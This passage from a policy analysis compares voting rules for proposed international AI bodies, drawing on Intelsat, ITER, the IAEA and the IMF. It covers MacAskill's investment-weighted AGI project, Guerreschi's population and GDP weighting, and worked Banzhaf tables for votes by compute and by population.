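Intelsat's rule protected the allies better than a two-thirds majority would have. With 61 votes, the United States would have needed only 5.7 more for two-thirds, which the United Kingdom alone could have supplied. Because the rule requires a fixed number of votes beyond the largest member's, it also prevents that member from deciding alone, however large its share grows. The same rule in MacAskill's treaty text would require the United States to find allies even if companies bought all the shares on offer.

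In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

### How the United States lost its majority

The interim agreement required the United States to convene a conference on permanent arrangements. Negotiations began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. According to Forethought, Washington deliberately accepted that it would probably have less influence later in return for speed and control over the early decisions. Shifflet (1985), in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and Intelsat*, argues instead that the US government meant Comsat to stay in charge indefinitely and did not plan for Comsat's smaller role. The US negotiators may have expected to lose some influence, but less than they did.

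Under the permanent agreement, which the United Nations (1981) published in its treaty series, a member's investment share followed its actual use of the satellites. No member of the Board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members divided any excess equally. There were two ways to pass a decision of substance:

- at least four Board members with two-thirds of the votes between them supported it, or
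- all but three of the Board members supported it, whatever their votes.

A member with 40% of the votes therefore needed at least three others to pass anything. It also could not block a decision alone, because the rest of the Board could use the second route unless three more members withheld their support. The United States thus lost both its majority and its veto.

Small users also gained representation. Five or more from the same region could share a Board seat regardless of their investment, although there were at most five such seats. Each member state had one vote in a new Assembly of Parties, which considered general policy and confirmed the Board's choice of director. MacAskill's proposal has no equivalent of the regional seats or the Assembly.

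Comsat stopped managing Intelsat in 1979. By July 1996 it held 19% of the investment, still the largest share among 139 members, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business.

MacAskill also calls his treaty an interim arrangement. Permanent terms would follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Until then, nothing would reduce the American 52%. The note does not explain how members would adopt the permanent terms, and if these counted as an amendment, the United States could block them.

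The allies would also negotiate from a weaker position than the Europeans did in 1969. Both sides then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which gave the United States a reason to settle. By the time the AGI project's permanent terms were due, the United States might already have the technology it wanted, and its lead might have grown. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may then be less willing to make this kind of trade.

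### ITER and the use of unanimity

ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor, has also tied votes to investment. Europe has 45.6% of the votes, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States have about 9.1% each. If a simple majority is enough for a decision, Europe needs only one partner to win a vote, and the other six can outvote it only if they all agree.

The most important decisions need unanimity, so the weights matter less than they seem to. Forethought's list of these decisions includes the budget, the choice of director, the division of costs, new members and amendments. China and Russia could accept a system that gave Europe five times their votes because Europe could not use those votes to impose a budget or a new treaty on them.

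ITER is therefore evidence that rivals of the United States will accept votes in proportion to investment, but only with strong protection. Similar protection in the AGI project would slow decisions by giving every member a veto over the most important questions. ITER is also an imperfect comparison, because a fusion experiment has much less military importance than AGI.

### The case for sharing control with Washington in the lead

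MacAskill's first aim is political feasibility. His second is for the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it could slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous point. His third is to keep any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence. He thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear the others and demand checks on them.

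Intelsat's history suggests that such an agreement can be reached quickly. Countries signed the interim agreement two years after an American law created Comsat in August 1962. The United States kept the group of negotiating countries small and did not negotiate through the UN, where it expected developing countries to want one vote per state. Intelsat's satellites covered the whole world by 1969.

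The United States shared control of Intelsat even though it had the technology and money to build the system alone. It wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and more influence in developing countries. It also wanted to avoid a monopoly by AT&T, its largest telephone company, which would mainly have served rich countries. And it needed foreign governments to approve radio frequencies and ground stations.

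A joint AGI project would give the United States money, foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Its allies would have more leverage than they had in the 1960s, because the United States depends on them for chips and chipmaking machines. They could threaten to withhold these or to start their own project. MacAskill admits that many such threats seem unlikely now, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close. The allies' reason to join is that they might otherwise have no say in an American project.

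MacAskill's own expectations weaken this argument. He thinks Washington is more likely to join if its leaders expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly, but he thinks they will more likely see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, the main attraction would be sharing the costs, and Washington would have less reason to give up control over major decisions.

American allies would probably accept weighted votes. Forethought points out that the United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. It cautions that states may tolerate such small shares only in lending institutions, or where members contribute a lot of money. Members of the AGI project would probably contribute that much, but a bad decision about AGI might harm a small shareholder much more than a bad decision by a bank would.

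### Objections and replies

Even if China bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision without help from at least one founder. It might prefer to build AGI itself, and MacAskill counts a race or a conflict among the risks of leaving China out. He replies that a UN-led project would be less feasible, would concede more to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council. He also hopes that a share of the benefits would discourage outsiders from racing or stealing the models.

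The project would also have little legitimacy. Nine countries with less than a tenth of the world's people would own 67% of it. MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. This is a reasonable defence for major decisions, if the founders' rule is in the treaty, but not for ordinary decisions, which one country would still make.

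Another objection is that the largest investor would gain the most. Profits, like votes, would be shared in proportion to investment, and MacAskill himself writes that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". Allocating votes by investment made sense for satellites because a bad choice of system mainly hurt the members that had paid for it. But a dangerous AI system could harm people in countries that had invested nothing, while the state with the most votes would profit most from releasing it early.

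MacAskill relies partly on physical safeguards against American control. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state could shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards could restrain a government that was ready to ignore the votes.

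But he concedes that the United States might refuse the shutdown switches. He suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. The United States could then keep its chips running whatever its allies did.

MacAskill is not confident that an international project is the best option. He worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power, and has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) also consider that AGI might change little at first and competitors might soon catch up, in which case a monopoly under American leadership would be much harder to justify.

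## Votes in proportion to population or computing power

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist and former technology executive, wants a global assembly of states to write an AI treaty by weighted vote. His Harnessing AI Risk Initiative set out the fullest version of the voting rule in spring 2024, with votes weighted "primarily on population size and GDP". The treaty would create one organisation to set safety standards, ban dangerous AI and run its own laboratory, which would cost more than $15 billion.

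The weights apply to the assembly that drafts the treaty. That assembly would decide who votes in the new organisation, so states with more voting weight at the drafting stage could give themselves a strong position on the Board.

GDP would count only temporarily. The Initiative justifies counting it by the large differences in power between states, and by the three billion people who cannot read or have no internet access. The organisation would have to bring literacy and internet access to nearly everyone by a deadline, while the influence of GDP fell to zero. But GDP is a crude substitute for literacy, because a poor country where almost everyone can read would lose votes along with other poor countries.

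Citizens would directly elect 20% of the delegates, and a random draw would pick another 5%. Governments would presumably appoint the other 75%.

The Initiative gives no formula for combining population and GDP. If the two counted equally, the United States, with about 4% of the world's people and 26% of its output, would get 15% of the votes. China has about 17% of each and would get 17%. India, with 18% of the people and 4% of the output, would get 11%. Once GDP stopped counting, India would rise to 18% and China, the main rival of the United States, would stay at 17%, while the United States would fall to 4%. An American government would have to agree in advance to lose almost three-quarters of its votes.

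### How the rule changed

The first version, *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (October 2023), had no vote weights and required only that the United States and China join together or not at all. In March 2024, Guerreschi and Savio suggested that the two countries could join on equal terms or with "moderately higher decision-making power", in an essay on the Annapolis Convention of 1786, which led to the US Constitution.

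The next month, the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) proposed weighting votes by population and GDP. In May, *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* added a vaguer criterion, power, by proposing that "richer, more populous, and powerful states" have more votes until the gap in literacy and internet access closed.

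Guerreschi expected this to produce a balance like that of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international authority. As he describes it, 11 states would have governed that authority without a veto, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Those five would have had 45% of the votes. The same five would have about 38% if population and GDP counted equally and about 25% if only population counted, so the resemblance would fade as GDP lost influence.

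By January 2025, the description no longer mentioned population. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) proposed giving "China, the US and other powerful states more decision-making power" for the sake of "geopolitical realism", and did not say when the advantage would end. He also argued that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty.

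Guerreschi has since changed his mind, and in late 2025 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI turned from recruiting a broad group of states to lobbying people who might influence President Trump. It now campaigns for a treaty led by the United States and China. Guerreschi says that even a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would not matter without those two. He does not mention vote weights in his explanation.

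### How the superpowers would bargain for extra votes

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's 2024 *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* would let all states join on equal terms, but its assembly would be "statutorily ready to compromise by giving substantial more voting weight to AI superpowers". The submission leaves the size of this extra weight to negotiation, sets no upper limit on it and does not specify who would approve it.

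*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* would also give the first seven states and private AI laboratories to join temporary economic and political advantages, including extra votes. These early members would agree on the assembly's first rules. The superpowers could let them do the drafting and then demand concessions in exchange for joining. The early members would find it hard to refuse because, as Guerreschi says, the treaty cannot achieve its safety aims without the United States and China.

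The United States and China would have to join together, so if one applied first, its participation would be suspended until the other applied too. Either country could therefore keep the other out by staying out itself, and could ask for more votes in return for joining.

Guerreschi and Savio would make the treaty binding once 65% of the participating states had ratified it. If each state counted once, this would give smaller states some protection, because a few populous or rich states could not bring the treaty into force by themselves.

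### Votes by share of compute

No published proposal appears to give states votes in proportion to their compute, meaning their capacity to train and run AI models. Guerreschi's proposal is similar in giving extra votes to "AI superpowers", but it includes no measure of which states qualify. Belfield (2025), in *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI*, uses compute to decide which rules apply to AI developers, but not to divide votes in the IAEA-style agency that would monitor those rules. The closest precedent is Spain's 1982 proposal to award designated seats on the IAEA's Board by nuclear generating capacity.

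There is still a case for weighting votes by computing power. The states with the most compute would give up the most under any limit on AI, and like the uranium producers of 1956, they could argue that the agency needs them. Commodity organisations began to weight votes for similar reasons after the First World War. Their work was narrow, and they could base votes on exports and imports, which were easy to define.

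### A worked example

On a hypothetical Board of eight members, the United States, China and India each have their own seat, and the other five seats belong to groups of states, each of which casts its votes as one. The IMF works in a similar way. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes how IMF members form groups, each of which chooses a director to vote for the whole group on a board of 25.

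The compute shares come from two sources. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share at roughly 5%. That leaves 13% for the rest of the world. The table gives only the total for this group because its division among countries doesn't affect the results. The population shares are UN projections for 2025.

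All figures are percentages, and the voting power is the Banzhaf count.

| Board member | Share of compute | Power by compute (simple majority or two-thirds) | Share of population | Power by population (simple majority) | Power by population (two-thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| China | 10 | 0 | 17 | 15 | 18 |
| Europe without Russia | 5 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
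| India | part of 13 | 0 | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Rest of Asia | part of 13 | 0 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Africa | part of 13 | 0 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | part of 13 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Russia, Canada and Oceania | part of 13 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Under a simple majority, a state with more than half the votes could decide every question alone, as the United States could with its 52% under MacAskill's investment rule. If votes followed computing power, the United States would have more than two-thirds of them, so it could decide alone even under a two-thirds rule.

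The IMF's higher thresholds would not limit the United States much either. It could still pass decisions alone if they required 70% of the votes. At 85% it would need 13 of the other 28 votes to pass a decision, but could still block any decision by itself.

If votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would be unlikely to lose its majority soon. In its main scenario for 2031, Europe 2031 expects the United States to have about 69% of the world's compute, China about 15%, Europe about 5% and other countries about 11%. In a more hopeful scenario, Europe triples its share to 15%, mostly by reducing the American share to about 60%. The United States would then need a partner such as China or Europe for a two-thirds decision, but could still decide every ordinary question alone.

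The other seven members would gain nothing by voting. Forethought lists lower compliance among the drawbacks of weighted voting, and an agency that inspects data centres depends on compliance more than a bank does.

Weighting votes by population would almost reverse the American position. The United States would have about as much power as the group of Russia, Canada and Oceania, and even with that group and Europe it would have only 14% of the votes. India, China and Africa together could pass any ordinary decision. India and China together could block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority, because the other six members would have only 65% of the votes.

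These results are simpler than they would be in practice because they treat each group as one voter. "Rest of Asia" includes Iran, Israel, Japan, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which are unlikely to agree on a common vote about inspections. If every state voted separately, India and China would be by far the largest members, and small states might have very little influence. On the IMF's larger Board of Governors, where every country has its own votes, only 77 of 188 countries have any power according to the Felsenthal index. That index counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, so it gives small states less power than the Banzhaf count does.

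### Requiring a majority on both measures

The IAEA's 1988 working group tested six ways of dividing seats and advised against relying on any single factor. An AI agency could combine two, passing a proposal only if its supporters had a majority of both compute and population. *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?*, a plan on Guerreschi's website, similarly uses two thresholds. The next step towards an assembly would follow once half of the UN's members, together containing half of the world's people, had joined.

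The same eight members would then have the following percentages of the voting power:

| Board member | Majority on both measures | Two-thirds on both measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 25 |
| Rest of Asia | 17 | 19 |
| Africa | 12 | 16 |
| India | 11 | 14 |
| China | 10 | 14 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 5 |
| Europe without Russia | 6 | 5 |
| Russia, Canada and Oceania | 2 | 3 |

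Under a simple majority on both measures, 67 combinations of members can pass a proposal. The United States is decisive in all of them, because the other seven members have only 28% of the compute. China is decisive in 19. The number of combinations in which each member is decisive, added across all eight members, is 190, which gives the United States 35% of the voting power and China 10%.

The United States would keep a veto but could no longer act alone. It has 4% of the population and would need the votes of members with another 47%, which means at least three of the other seven. Its traditional allies could not supply that share, because Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea together have about a tenth of the world's people. If both measures required a two-thirds majority, the United States would need at least four partners, and India and China together could block it.

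This is a much better rule than compute alone, but it treats the two leading AI states very differently. The United States, Africa, Europe and the rest of Asia could approve an inspection of a data centre in China with at least 77% of the compute and 54% of the population, but nobody could approve an inspection in the United States without American consent. China has a veto in the US–China draft, so it would have little reason to accept a rule that gives it none.

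One remedy is to adapt a rule from the Council of the European Union, where at least four states must oppose a law to block it. If blocking a proposal required opposition from at least two Board members, the United States would need the support of one of the other seven to protect itself from an inspection. It might well refuse to join on those terms.

### What counts as a state's compute

A treaty would have to choose whether to count the compute in a state's territory, the compute its companies own or the compute its companies use. If an American company built a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and rented it to a Chinese developer, the votes would go to the UAE under the first rule, the United States under the second and China under the third.

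The first two rules give similar results for the United States. The 72% in the worked example is compute that ended up in the country. By ownership, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The full American share by ownership must be higher, since other American companies also own chips.

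The choice matters more for states that host other countries' companies. Developers have announced 5 gigawatts of data centres in the UAE. If they build all of it, the country will host more than 1% of the capacity that Europe 2031 expects worldwide in 2031, about ten times its share of the population. Much of this compute might belong to foreigners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* makes the general point that a machine's location settles neither who owns it nor who can use it, because many of the largest systems serve customers through the cloud. (The full survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is also the best record of how national shares have moved.)

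Counting compute by who uses it would be harder still. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of their compute from cloud companies in early 2026, and Epoch assigns such chips to the cloud company. Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its search engine and its cloud customers. Epoch first published separate estimates of who uses compute in September 2026, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers only five leading developers.

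If votes were proportional to computing power, each country's share would depend on how that power was measured. China has about 11% of the world's AI compute by electricity consumption but only about 5% by computing performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. China would want votes based on electricity consumption, while the United States would want them based on performance.

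None of these rules measures what a government controls. Most of the chips belong to private companies, and the "China" category in Epoch's ownership data covers companies based there, not the Chinese state. A government can regulate or seize the data centres in its territory, which is an argument for counting by location.

### How fast the shares move

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that China's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 20% in early 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, then fell to around 15% by March 2025, though it notes that the peak may partly reflect gaps in its early data. If the figures are right, votes in proportion to computing power would have let China block any two-thirds decision in 2022. By March 2025 it could no longer have done so, because the United States held around 75%, enough to pass a decision alone.

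According to Stanford HAI's estimate, the world's stock of compute has also multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, a state that built nothing for a year would lose 70% of its share. Updating the votes every year would produce constant disputes over the figures, but updating them every five years would usually leave them badly out of date.

A cap on chip production would slow these changes, but it would also preserve the shares states had when it took effect. States that expected a cap would have a strong reason to buy chips before then.

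### Building more and declaring more

Allocating votes by computing power would reward the activity that the agency exists to limit. A government could build data centres to gain votes, then use those votes to loosen the limits. The IAEA never had quite this problem because it does not try to prevent the use of reactors for electricity, whereas the large chip clusters that run ordinary AI services can also train dangerous models.

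A treaty could weaken this incentive by counting only the compute that inspectors monitor, which might also give states a reason to declare chips they would otherwise hide. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Under this rule, China would have fewer votes if it kept these chips secret.

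In practice the reward would be too small to change much. A few more percentage points of the vote would give China no power while the United States held more than two-thirds. And a state planning a secret training run would probably value its hidden chips more than the extra votes.

States could also declare more computing power than they have, and even published figures can be wrong. Voronoi (2025) ranked the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, although Stanford HAI estimates that the whole world has 17.1 million. The ranking lists only about 188,000 chips for the UAE, so its total presumably includes unbuilt data centres. The UAE would have more than a quarter of the votes if they were allocated using the ranking's figures.

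Inspectors could catch a large exaggeration of a state's computing power by visiting, but smaller ones would be harder to detect, such as old or broken chips kept in racks to gain votes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that meters built into chips, and cryptographic proof of how much compute a training run used, do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governance. An agency would therefore have to allocate votes largely from documents and chip counts supplied by its members.

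### Population as a measure

Population avoids most of these problems. It changes slowly, the UN publishes estimates for every country, and no government can increase it much before a vote. The estimates are imperfect, partly because India last completed a census in 2011, but an error of a few million would rarely change a result.

The weakness of allocating votes by population is that population has little to do with AI. The Netherlands would have 0.2% of the votes, although the chip industry depends on Dutch machines. India would have more votes than the United States, Europe or Latin America, with a small fraction of the American compute. Supporters can reply that a dangerous AI system would harm people wherever the chips were. That is a good argument for giving populous countries a real say over safety limits, but a weaker one for technical decisions, such as whether to inspect a particular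 facility.

Weighting votes by population also assumes that a government speaks for its people. China's government would cast votes on behalf of 1.4 billion people who cannot vote it out of office, and even an elected government would cast votes on behalf of citizens who opposed it.

Guerreschi has defended including states considered undemocratic. *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* describes their political systems as entrenched, legitimate and often about as democratic as Western ones. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) added that the danger of AI spreading without control requires every state to compromise on its ethical preferences.

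The second point is a good reason to admit China to an agency, which could hardly work without it, but it does not justify giving a government more votes for every person it rules. With population weights, an authoritarian government's influence grows with the number of people who have no say in how it votes, whereas one vote per state gives it the same vote as any other government.

Guerreschi's directly elected delegates could reduce this problem, since they might vote against their own governments. But they would make up only a fifth of the assembly, and their independence would depend on free elections. *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?* would require governments to protect free speech, private communications and the secret ballot for citizens taking part. China's government might refuse this even for a debate about AI. Under the rule that the two superpowers must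 join together, its refusal would also keep the United States out.

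## What the remaining agency proposals say about the board

The ISIA draft, the US–China draft, MacAskill's AGI project and Guerreschi's assembly all have some rule, however rough, for casting votes. Several other well-known plans for an AI agency have none. They set limits on training runs to the nearest power of ten but leave open who could change them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country regulates AI to an agreed standard. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international laboratory a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also drafted a treaty in 2023 that would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 operations to develop and regulate those that took more than 10^21. Belfield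 proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty requiring states to pause the development of any model that public testing bodies judged too dangerous.

| Proposal | What the body could decide | Who would govern it | How they would vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | whether a country meets the standards, and so whether it can trade freely in AI | states with frontier AI, other states, technical experts and civil society | left open, with several options |
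| MAGIC | which advanced AI to build, and when | member states, with no board described | not specified |
| Compute-cap treaty | the training limits, and whether to lift the ban | a yearly conference of all parties, and later an agency | not specified |
| International AI Agency | whether a country meets the standards, and so whether it can import advanced chips | not specified, but probably US allies without China | not specified |
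| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | the training threshold, and whether a developer must pause | national AI safety institutes | not specified |

### Why the missing rules matter

Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside political feasibility, and Trager and colleagues expect the founders of an organisation to settle its Board. Short proposals can reasonably leave some details to negotiators, but the voting rule determines who can lower the training limits in these plans. Those limits will have to keep falling, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

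The highest proposed limit is 10,000 times the lowest. According to a review of earlier proposals by Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil would start regulating at 10^21 operations, the treaty drafter Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Trager and colleagues at 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. The review also cites a suggestion by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. A Plenary that meets once a year could not do that, so the power to revise them would probably pass to a Board or to technical staff.

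Under the compute-cap treaty, all parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The treaty has no voting rule for this meeting. It would take effect 60 days after only two states had ratified it, and each would in effect have a veto, as in the US–China draft, because neither could outvote the other. If a third state joined, the three would have to agree on a voting rule, and the first two could refuse any rule that put them in a minority.

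The parties would also promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency. It would adjust the limits and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The treaty therefore leaves its most important decision to a body that has no members yet, and does not settle whether the Geneva conference could overrule that body. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

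Bilge's Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation (2023) would create a commission and a joint laboratory. Only the laboratory could train models with more than 10^23 operations, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti and Bilge wrote with two others, also recommends basing limits on compute rather than model size, because compute is easier to monitor.

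The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed in 2024, uses levels of risk instead of a numerical limit. An international laboratory would develop any AI above a "tolerable" level. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could develop AI until adequate controls were available. Inspectors can count chips and operations, but someone would have to judge whether a risk is tolerable, so the choice of judges would matter even more than under a numerical limit.

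A framework convention starts with general obligations and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour this type of treaty for AI, advise negotiators to specify verification arrangements at the start and create an institution to carry them out. The same advice makes sense for voting rules, because states may accept a fair rule more easily before they know which votes they will lose.

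### Control of a single laboratory

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and would build stronger models only after proving the first ones safe. It would also lower the training limit for everyone else as algorithms improved. Whoever ran it would therefore decide how fast advanced AI developed worldwide.

Hausenloy and colleagues write that membership would let states outside the AI race "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but they provide no seat or vote for doing so. They suggest that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the project, with an early promise that all others could join. As many states as possible would observe the ban, while only a small group of researchers would work on the most advanced systems. The laboratory would select them for their expertise, after security checks, and with as much international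 representation as possible. A state could therefore give up advanced AI at home without having any of its own people in the laboratory.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) describes the consortium as a form of democratic oversight. Work would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe and beneficial. This gives experts a role, but the paper does not specify which leaders would take part, how many would have to agree, or what would happen if the experts disagreed with them.

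The gap is more serious for MAGIC than for an agency that only inspects, because a few states that took control of MAGIC would already have the only advanced AI. If they took control of an inspection agency, they could exempt themselves from the limits, but they would still have to build their own systems.

### What "like the IAEA" would mean for AI

Belfield's agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the standards. Belfield takes the agency's tasks from the IAEA but does not describe a Board. If the founders also copied the IAEA's Board, the outgoing Board would designate the ten "most advanced" members, as it does at the IAEA.

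An AI agency could not apply this rule to its first Board, because there would be no outgoing Board to designate members. The founders would have to choose the first members themselves or appoint someone to do it, and those members would then help choose their successors.

They would also have to define "most advanced". South Korea would do well if countries were judged by their number of AI models, and the Netherlands would do well if they were judged by chipmaking.

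Even reserving ten seats for the most advanced members would have a different effect. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. Ten states (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union agreed to form a network of these institutes. If those ten states founded the agency, each would have a reserved seat. Later members would have to displace a founder or compete for elected seats.

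Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. The obstacles to including China are its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American controls on chip exports, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. A Board of allies would probably agree more easily, but its inspectors would have no access to China's data centres. A Board on which China had no vote could also cut off its access to foreign chips. Belfield concedes that critics might see the chip agreement as an unfair division of the world, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replies that existing export controls already cut China off and that the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

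Trager and colleagues adapt the IAEA's rule more deliberately. They suggest that reserving seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries might ease conflicts among powerful states. A built-in mechanism would adjust representation as other states caught up, and states without frontier AI would still have a say.

Such a mechanism would probably need a fixed measure and a timetable, since the IAEA's rule also allows for change, but largely the same states have held the designated seats since 1957.

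Trager and colleagues also list three ways to give some states more influence: votes weighted by a measure such as GDP, permanent seats, and consensus, which they think tends to favour powerful states in practice. They accept that the organisation might be less fair and legitimate as a result, since powerful states might otherwise stay out. They do not choose among the three, even though every member could block a decision under consensus and most would have almost no votes if votes were weighted by GDP.

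They expect the Board to be harder to run than the IAEA's. States with nuclear weapons share an interest in keeping them from others, but the permanent members of the Security Council have partly conflicting interests in regulating AI. Some of them might use the organisation to find out what their rivals' companies can do.

Their design reduces this last danger by leaving national regulators to supervise AI companies. The organisation would examine each country's regulation and would monitor companies directly only if their government asked. A hostile Board majority would then have fewer chances to learn trade secrets, but it could still refuse to certify a country.

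In the stricter version of the plan, a state could keep its certificate only if its laws restricted trade with uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues count this as an advantage because enforcement would no longer depend on states' willingness to punish a violator. But an unfair refusal of a certificate would also take effect automatically, and other states would have to act together to stop it.

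### A project in which one government decides

Belfield considers three voting options in a separate proposal for a joint AI project by the United States, its allies and leading companies. The options are consensus, a simple majority with one vote per state, and a system modelled on the IMF and the World Bank that would give extra votes for financial contributions.

Belfield expects the United States to reject all three, since they risk deadlock or would let other members outvote it. More likely, the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult its partners. Unlike the allies in MacAskill's project, these partners would have no vote on major decisions. They could complain or withdraw, and their role in the chip supply chain would give them some leverage.

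Belfield also suggests that the International AI Agency could oversee this project. If the agency had no members outside the alliance, the same governments would run the project and supervise the inspectors. A rule against members voting on their own cases would not help much, because it might leave nobody to vote.

Chips could enforce a veto more directly. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which would be "akin to distributing a veto". Any key holder could block a run whatever the Board decided, so a treaty that relied on such chips would have to allocate the keys as carefully as the seats. But the technology still needs development and would come only with new generations of chips.

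### National institutes in place of a Board

Scholefield and colleagues would give the central decisions to AI safety institutes, which would set and revise the compute threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the treaty's member states would have to make sure that development paused.

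Under this plan, people who already test AI models would make the technical judgements. The plan also has no exemption for an international laboratory, so it doesn't need to settle who would control one. But the institutes belong to governments, and the treaty has no rule for what happens when they disagree.

Suppose that the American institute approves a model from an American company and the British institute considers it too dangerous. There are at least three ways to resolve this:

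- If the home country's institute decides, the model goes ahead, and every government in effect judges its own companies.
- If any institute can order a pause, the model stops, and every government has a veto over every other country's AI industry.
- If the majority decides, the result depends on which countries have institutes and whether each has one vote.

In practice the home country would have a strong advantage. Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning by Marta Ziosi and others that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and would therefore have to accept one another's results. China, which the treaty needs as a member, had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

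Scholefield and colleagues think inspections by an international body could reduce suspicion between states. That body would need a board too, or some other way of deciding whom to inspect.

### Seats for experts, civil society and companies

Trager and colleagues want four groups on the Board: states with frontier AI, other states, technical experts and representatives of civil society. They don't say how many seats each group would have. Suppose that each had five of 20. Any three groups would then have 15 votes, enough to pass a decision even if it needed two-thirds of the Board (14 votes). The states with frontier AI could therefore lose a vote on closing their own data centres. They would need two votes from outside their group to reach the seven that block a two-thirds decision.

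The result would depend heavily on who chose the experts. Some experts nominated by governments might vote as their governments wished, and many of those chosen by professional bodies might come from the countries and companies that lead in AI.

Trager and colleagues mention the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry, as one model. Its assembly has an environmental, a social and an economic chamber, each with a third of the votes. Business interests therefore cannot prevail without support from at least one other chamber, which makes it harder for the industry to take over the body that regulates it.

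Companies could also have seats. Trager and colleagues point to Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which both include companies as well as governments and charities in their governing bodies. Two of the twelve people who wrote the proposal worked at Microsoft, although the proposal does not necessarily represent Microsoft's views.

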